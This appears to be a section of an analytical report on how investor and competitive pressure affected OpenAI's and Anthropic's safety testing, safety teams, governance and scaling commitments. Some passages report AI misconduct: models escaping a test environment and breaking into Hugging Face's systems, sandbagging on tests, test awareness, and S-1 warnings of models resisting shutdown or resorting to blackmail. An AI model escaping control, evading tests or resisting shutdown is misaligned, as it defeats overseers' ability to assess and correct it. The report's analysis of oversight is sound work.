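A lab can also save time and money by giving safety researchers fewer resources. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of its computing power to this work over four years. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites unnamed sources who said the company never did so.

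Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company didn't immediately respond to Quartz's questions. OODA Loop reported a similar account from a member of the team, who said OpenAI often refused even a fraction of the amount it had promised. These reports may rely on some of the same people. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is right, the team got at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised.

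The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could have argued in early 2024 that most of the computing power was still to come. That argument became much weaker in May, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and the company folded the team's work into other research. Goldman (2024) reported the closure, citing Bloomberg. Leike wrote that he had disagreed for quite some time with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities".

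Superalignment did long-term research, so closing the team didn't remove a test from the next launch. But the chips it had asked for could be used to train or run products instead. Labs may be more tempted to divert chips than to save on wages, because a few dozen researchers cost little compared with the computers they want to use. A lab that needs money could keep its safety staff but give them too few chips to do their work.

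Nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by August 2024, a former researcher said in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Resignations differ from cuts because a company can replace people who leave, but OpenAI itself chose to reorganise its safety staff in 2026. In February, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other jobs (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). In July, it merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

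The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told ETV Bharat that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't dispute that it divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

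Spreading specialists across product teams could improve testing. They may hear about problems earlier, and engineers can easily ignore a central team that only writes reports. But specialists may find it harder to oppose the launch date of a team they belong to. The cyber and biology specialists may also each find a model acceptable when someone who saw both sets of results would have worried. Having the specialists report to Jain should help with both problems, as long as she can enforce a delay.

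The link to funding is stronger here than in the testing cases, but still circumstantial. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was preparing for an IPO and described the reorganisation as streamlining. Sam Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core business. A company about to sell shares has reason to look well organised and cheap to run, but the reports don't show that an investor asked for the reorganisation or that it brought any launch forward.

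Labs have also moved staff towards safety. OpenAI shifted resources towards it in August, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and compliance teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Dario Amodei announced this 11 days after Anthropic's IPO, when the company had plenty of cash, so it is weak evidence of what a lab would do when money is short.

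### A model that nobody was monitoring

OpenAI's most serious known lapse of 2026 happened during testing. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the models reached the internet using a "zero-day", a previously unknown software flaw.

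OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system checks all the text a model produces and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

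On a fixed number of chips, that would lengthen a ten-week training run to about twelve weeks. This would cost much more than a testing team's wages, so a lab in a hurry has a strong incentive to believe that a model doesn't need monitoring. But Pachocki's explanation describes a mistaken forecast, and doesn't suggest that OpenAI left the monitoring off to save time or please investors.

Fortune reported that some safety experts thought the models might have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI's own rules were supposed to make it pause their development. The framework puts a model at that level if it can develop working zero-days for many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. One break-in doesn't show the first ability, but it could be a sign of the second.

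OpenAI evidently disagreed with these experts, since *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September, calls Astra the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI may have been right, because it had seen test results that outsiders hadn't. But it was judging its own model, and the milder category meant it didn't have to stop. NASA's managers were similarly able to keep flying after they declined to classify the foam loss as an anomaly.

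### Where the deadlines came from

Each row below gives the public explanation for a deadline or decision. "Neither" means that the reports and the company's reply don't name funders or rivals as the cause.

| Date | Model or team | Shortened or missing | Who says so | Company's reply | Funders or rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft's AI products | Some testing left until after release | A Microsoft vice-president | A lab can't build a perfect product | Neither |
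| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Most of the promised computing power | Unnamed sources | No immediate response to Quartz | Neither |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Catastrophic-risk tests done in a week | Three unnamed people | Stressful, but no corners cut | Neither; OpenAI's leaders set the date |
| April 2025 | New OpenAI models | Testing cut from months to days | Eight people, most or all unnamed | Pointed to its updated framework | Rivals |
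| July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Monitoring during a test | OpenAI | It had underestimated the model | Neither |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | A single team for catastrophic risks | Financial Times | Denies disbanding the team | Neither, but an IPO was approaching |

Most of the table's entries are about OpenAI, partly because its current and former staff have talked to reporters. A lab that rushed its tests just as much wouldn't appear if its testers kept quiet. The last column has a similar weakness, because executives who choose a launch date with a funding round in mind don't have to tell the testers why.

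### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Competition also appears in OpenAI's written rules. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

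There is a reasonable case for such a rule. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a similar model, and it loses customers to a less careful company.

If every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab could set the standard for the rest. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI might start at 80, another careful lab at 70 and a careless one at 40. Once the careless lab released its model, OpenAI and the other careful lab could both drop to 45 and still be more protective than the careless lab. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if OpenAI applies it strictly, but OpenAI would be assessing the effects of its own decision.

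The exception could also make it harder to resist funders. A manager with a fixed rule can tell an impatient investor that the company isn't allowed to launch yet, but if the rule depends on what rivals have done, the investor can ask whether a competitor's latest release has already met the condition. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has made its promises more flexible. In 2026, it changed its commitment to pause development.

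OpenAI may find the first condition hard to meet, because it can hardly confirm that rivals' safeguards are weaker if it can't see them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, OpenAI said it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. As an example, OpenAI cited its own suspension of training, which it said had made it lose ground to competitors. It added precautions then despite its uncertainty about rivals, although the clause might have tempted it to relax them. It also proposed common standards so that careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

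The clause still appears to be in force, but it is unclear whether it will survive OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it still used the framework to classify Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" to write down its newer practices. No replacement for the April 2025 version had come to light by early December.

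### Can automated tests replace longer ones?

OpenAI defends faster testing mainly by saying that it has better tools. It argued in the 2025 framework that labs could now improve their models more often and with less training, so they needed automated tests that could keep up. It also planned "periodic deeper dives" to check that the automated tests were working.

This is a sensible plan, and a week of testing in 2025 may well have covered more than a week in 2023. OpenAI could run an experiment to check whether it covered as much as six months. It could give the same model to an automated system for a week and to a team of experts for several months, without sharing results between them. If the automated system found nearly all the serious problems that the experts found, the defence would be much more convincing.

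The experiment would need to include many faults. Even if the automated system caught all 30 serious faults in a trial, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI would also have to report which faults the system missed, because missing one way to make a biological weapon is worse than missing 20 rude answers. It would also have to keep counting faults after the launch, since both methods might miss the same ones.

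The deeper dives could supply some of this evidence, but in the framework OpenAI says only that it intends to do them, and gives no results alongside its argument for faster tests. When Obsolete asked about the shorter tests, OpenAI's spokesperson also pointed to the framework, though a policy can't show how well the tests work. The Decoder noted that OpenAI planned to publish a report on each new model's abilities and another on its safeguards. Those reports would help outsiders judge OpenAI's defence if they included the time spent on each test and the problems that only the slower methods found.

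Automated tests have a particular weakness with very capable models. The framework warns of "sandbagging", when a model behaves differently in a test than in real use. A model may recognise a standard set of questions more easily than an expert who changes approach halfway through. If so, running the same set many times would only make the lab more confident in a wrong answer. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also found that more capable models are harder to monitor, which is a problem for any system that uses software to read a model's reasoning.

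A lab can also shorten its tests by looking for fewer dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the 2025 framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Better automation doesn't justify this change, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for it.

OpenAI itself now puts less emphasis on speed. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It acknowledges that these requirements slow the company's releases. OpenAI still automates some of the work. For example, teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environment, and they can make more attempts in a week than human testers could in six months. But engineers still need time to close each gap the models find and check that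 the repair hasn't opened another.

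## How did OpenAI's need for capital change who controls it?

A committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board oversees the company's safety decisions, and the nonprofit also chooses the directors of the company, which sells ChatGPT. OpenAI changed this structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to raise money. Between those changes, four of the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, and five days later three of them had agreed to give up their seats.

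### A nonprofit that took investors' money

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. They wanted AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no owners, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so a donor who disliked their decisions could do little except stop giving. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in 2018.

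OpenAI's directors soon realised that donations wouldn't pay for their plans. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), the directors moved the staff and the business into a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the company.

The new company had a "capped-profit" structure. Investors and employees could receive only a set multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times, for example, a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The directors had no duty to make a profit for investors, and OpenAI warned each investor in writing that it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". But OpenAI also dropped the words about financial return from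 its mission.

Microsoft got a share of OpenAI's profits for its investment, but no say in who sat on the board. It still gained informal control, because OpenAI now relied on Microsoft's computers and on the prospect of more investment.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman in a video call. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman, the board's chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

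Microsoft publicly affirmed its partnership with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a fair reading of the legal position, and OpenAI's investors had agreed to this risk.

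The directors held out for two more days. On 19 November, they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research group. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives nearly 670 from 700. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

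The board gave way on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Investors couldn't outvote the directors, so they needed employees to put pressure on the board. Microsoft's offer made it much less risky for employees to threaten to leave, because each of them had another job waiting. It also weakened the directors' best argument for refusing to reinstate the chief executive. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power. A board that cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to keep the researchers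 at OpenAI under a chief executive it distrusted.

Employees may also have wanted to protect the value of their shares, some of which Thrive bought three months later. The letter alone can't show how many signed for that reason.

### How far safety was the reason

The board's announcement didn't mention a dangerous model or a skipped test. Fried and Reiter conclude from press reports that the directors acted at least partly because they thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly and not telling them enough. He had also clashed with director Helen Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

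The two complaints overlap. According to a later Wall Street Journal account that Fried and Reiter cite, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, so it couldn't have checked the product's safety beforehand. But directors of any company might dismiss a chief executive who didn't keep them informed, even if its products posed no safety risk.

Other evidence suggests that safety was not the only reason for Altman's dismissal. A source cited by Fan and Nguyen described a cultural difference in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercial products, while the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his allies favoured the nonprofit mission. Sutskever was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, but he publicly regretted it three days later and signed the employees' letter. Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman, also signed it. The signatories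 rejected the claim that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the departed directors, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They pointed to the senior safety staff who had left since Altman's return. Their argument supports the view that safety was important to the two directors, although they were also defending a decision that had lost them their seats.

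Safety was therefore probably one of several reasons. The directors might have won more support by explaining a specific danger, which employees and investors could have weighed against the company's possible collapse. Without that explanation, November 2023 is a clearer case of funders and staff overruling a board that had the legal right to ignore them than of funders overruling a safety decision.

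### Deadlines in the funding agreements

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's next investors set a timetable for the restructuring.

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't finish converting to a for-profit structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that only some investors had this right and that they might renegotiate instead. Even this weaker right mattered because OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

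OpenAI published its plan that December. According to Fortune (2024), the company wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business. The nonprofit would own a minority stake and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

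The Japanese investment company SoftBank then set a tighter deadline. On 31 March 2025, it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the main terms. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not recapitalised by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances.

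Missing SoftBank's deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, three times what it had raised in October. That deadline also came about nine months before the earlier investors' deadline. This staged financing is much stronger evidence of pressure than a launch that happens to come shortly before a funding round, because the sum, the date and the required change are all in a public document.

The required change was narrower than OpenAI's December plan. SoftBank's published condition concerned the "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing profits between investors, which included the profit caps. Nothing in the published terms required the nonprofit to give up control. SoftBank may have asked for that privately, or OpenAI's leaders may have assumed that investors wanted it. The leaders may also have wanted it themselves after November 2023.

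### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI couldn't simply abolish the nonprofit's role, because its assets belonged to a charity. The attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review on 9 October 2024, a week after the $6.6 billion round. In May 2025, after talks with Jennings and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Fortune (2025) reported that Bret Taylor also acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of the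 discussions.

SoftBank's deadline may have strengthened the attorneys general's bargaining position. OpenAI needed them not to object, and a long court case could have cost it $20 billion. A deadline usually strengthens the funder that sets it, but it can also strengthen anyone else whose consent the company needs by then.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

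| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
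| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth 9% to 19% of the company | 26%, plus possible extra shares |

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can. Under the old structure, Microsoft had no rights to AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market. The critics point out that this is no longer true.

### What investors gained

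Investors got ordinary shares with no limit on their profits. Microsoft held 27% of the new company, and other investors and employees held 47%. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December, which left it with a stake of about 11%.

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so it may look as if the nonprofit gained too. Whether it did depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI hasn't published the old caps, but suppose they had limited everyone except the nonprofit to $1 trillion in total. The nonprofit would then have received 2% of payouts until the others reached their limit, and everything after that. Ignoring the extra shares and any later dilution, the two structures compare as follows:

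| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better under the new structure unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. Investors gain most if AI becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. The extra shares would narrow the gap, but the Foundation receives them only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many there are.

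Investors also gained a little formal control. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12-month period. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak, because the Foundation can immediately replace anyone they remove. The threat of removal could still make a director more hesitant to block a profitable model.

### What the attorneys general required

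The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change the mission or sell important assets. The directors balance the mission with shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission.

This rule goes further than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. In the earlier example, a lab skipped a useful safety test because a delay might have cost it a $5 billion instalment. Under this rule, OpenAI's directors couldn't defend that choice by pointing to shareholders' losses. But money could still affect their decision, because they could argue that OpenAI needs the $5 billion to pursue its mission, or that a less careful rival would otherwise overtake it.

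The strongest safeguard is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's standards for launch. The employees in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend such steps.

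The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. If executives tell the board that a delay would endanger a funding round, he should hear about it.

The agreement also gives California ways to check on OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general needs to review the change. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes.

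The Foundation's oversight of the company has several weaknesses. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Directors on both boards have to supervise their own decisions. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, but that still allows a large overlap. OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's exact powers.

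Not For Private Gain argues that the committee's part-time directors can't oversee thousands of employees without their own staff and outside experts. It also warns that the extra shares give the Foundation a reason to favour speed. This incentive is weaker than an executive's because the shares would fund charitable work rather than pay the directors, but it can still be strong.

### What the jury decided in Musk's lawsuit

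Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. If he had won, the court might have had to decide whether OpenAI could take investors' money in this way. But on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure.

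The jurors found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was so much evidence supporting the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

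Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties as a charity. OpenAI argued that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, and the jury did not decide that either. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal would first have to overcome the finding about the deadline.

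The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's planned IPO, which the company has since postponed. The verdict doesn't show that the restructuring was good for the mission, and OpenAI still has to keep its promises to the attorneys general.

### Did investors override the mission?

One view is that investors gradually took over a charity. The nonprofit's directors lost their seats after they used their power against the wishes of Microsoft and Thrive. The new board oversaw a plan to give up the nonprofit's control, and only state officials stopped it. Investors still got rid of the profit caps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's remaining control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors' attempt to do so in November 2023 is arguably a counterexample,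 but it failed, so it doesn't help OpenAI's case much.

The other view is that OpenAI needed capital to pursue its mission, and the nonprofit kept the powers that matter most for safety. Musk's $38 million is less than a thousandth of the $41 billion that SoftBank and its co-investors eventually invested. A lab that relied on donations couldn't have trained the most capable models, and might have had little influence over the companies that did. The Foundation now has a much larger financial stake, and two attorneys general are watching how it uses its veto.

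OpenAI needed so much capital because it chose to compete at the frontier. A nonprofit could have studied AI safety or tested other companies' models for far less money. OpenAI's founders may have been right that they could do more good by building the technology themselves, but that choice meant they would have to keep satisfying the people who could pay for it.

Investors' behaviour since the restructuring fits both views. SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), although the Foundation still controlled the company. SoftBank may have accepted that the Foundation would sometimes put safety first, or it may have expected the Foundation never to stop anything important.

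The evidence supports the first view more strongly on profits than on control. Investors asked for an end to the profit caps, made $20 billion depend on a deadline, and got it. They got much less control than OpenAI's first plan offered them. But the nonprofit's board didn't insist on keeping its power, so a future board may not be eager to use that power.

The legal terms also can't prevent another revolt by staff. Employees still own shares, and rivals would still hire them. Fried and Reiter, who think such boards can harm both investors and the mission, say a crisis like the one in 2023 could happen again. But the Safety and Security Committee has a narrower power than the one the old board used, which may make it easier to exercise. The committee can stop the release of one model without dismissing anybody, and few employees would leave over a six-week delay. The best evidence that the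 Foundation's control is real would be a documented case of the committee stopping a release that OpenAI's executives and investors wanted.

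## What happened to Anthropic's safety commitments as it prepared to go public?

Altman's dismissal alarmed Anthropic's investors. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2023, they and the company's clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic also had an outside body with power over its board, but that body's members would choose directors, not run the company.

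Since then, Anthropic has withdrawn its best-known safety promise, given its founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, and sold shares to the public. It withdrew the promise about three months before it sent regulators its first draft S-1. The timing makes it natural to suspect that investors wanted the promise gone, but Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason.

### The Trust's original design

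Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. That year, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the founders as ceding control of the board to experts who would gain only a limited amount from the company's success. The Trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing but let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of directors they elect would grow in stages from a minority of the board to a majority. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their successors, so investors have no say in who serves.

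The founders also included a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. This was reasonable because trustees who choose their own successors might become incompetent or eccentric, and nobody else could replace them. But the failsafe also gave funders a possible way around the Trust. By the time of TIME's 2024 article, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google.

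The risk depended on how large a majority was needed to change the Trust, which Anthropic didn't disclose at first. Suppose founders and staff held 30% of the votes and outside investors held 70%. The investors could change the Trust alone if it took two-thirds of the votes, but they would need support from some founders or staff if it took three-quarters.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which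 said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its safety procedures.

Suppose tests during training showed that a model could soon guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and Anthropic's engineers needed four more months to protect the model from theft. Under the old policy, the company would have had to stop training until they finished. An executive who wanted to continue would first have had to change the policy publicly.

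Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now promises to hold back a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. For example, it would still wait four months if its nearest rival were a year behind, but could continue if the rival were only a month behind.

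The promise is therefore weakest when competition between labs is closest, which is also when a lab has the most reason to skip precautions. Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition is met, as OpenAI does with its exception for when rivals are careless.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If a careful lab stops, a careless one may build the same thing a few months later, and the careful lab will have less influence over customers and governments. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

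In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Risk reports could do this better than the old promise did, because they can describe the company's safeguards even if no model has crossed a threshold. Under the old promise, outsiders would learn little about those safeguards if the company never reached the point of pausing.

Critics objected that Anthropic was rewriting the terms of its promise after the fact. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the old text was very clear about when the company would pause. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others adopted equivalent policies, the commenter argued, it could have written that. This criticism is convincing even if the new policy is wiser. Some people may have joined or trusted Anthropic because of the promise,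 and they now know that it can drop a safety promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

The change may also matter outside Anthropic. GovAI notes that safety frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If legislators base laws on what labs already promise, they may pass weaker ones when a lab weakens its commitments.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more revisions by 8 July. One, in effect since 29 April, strengthened outside oversight by allowing the Trust to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and by requiring Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. Trustees with concerns can now get a second opinion more easily, but they no longer have an unconditional promise to hold the company to.

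### Did the change come from rivals or investors?

Direct evidence links the change to competitors. The executive who defended it said they were the reason, and the new policy has an appendix about them.

The evidence about investors is mostly circumstantial. A company that plans to sell shares has good reason to drop a promise that could halt its main source of growth without warning. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a September draft of its S-1 that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to consider warning buyers of its shares that one bad test result could stop the next model.

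Amodei said in February 2026 that the company was under incredible commercial pressure. This is the nearest thing to an admission of pressure from investors, but commercial pressure also comes from customers and competitors. His remark doesn't show that any investor asked Anthropic to change the policy.

Fear of rivals seems to have mattered more than a shortage of money in Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. At the end of September, Anthropic still held most of the capital it had raised, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 it published in October as saying that it won't slow frontier AI development alone. If a shortage of money had been the cause, Anthropic should have restored the promise once it had plenty. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also needed growth to pay for its computing commitments.

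### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

The public S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length alone is weak evidence of candour, since companies routinely list every risk they can think of to guard against lawsuits. But Wang and Soni report that SpaceX, which owns another AI lab, devoted only about 38 of its filing's 277 pages to risks. Some of Anthropic's warnings are also unusual. The company tells investors that its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to stay in operation, and that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

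Anthropic's warnings about testing bear most directly on safety decisions. In the September draft, it wrote that models may be aware they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that it may discover some abilities only after release, when they have caused a serious incident. CBS News reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the public filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

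Anthropic has some control over that last risk because it decides when to release its models. But in the draft, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Wharton School professor David Hsu told CBS News that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

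Shareholders who have read these warnings will find it harder to argue later that Anthropic misled them about a dangerous model, but the warnings don't oblige the company to test its models for longer.

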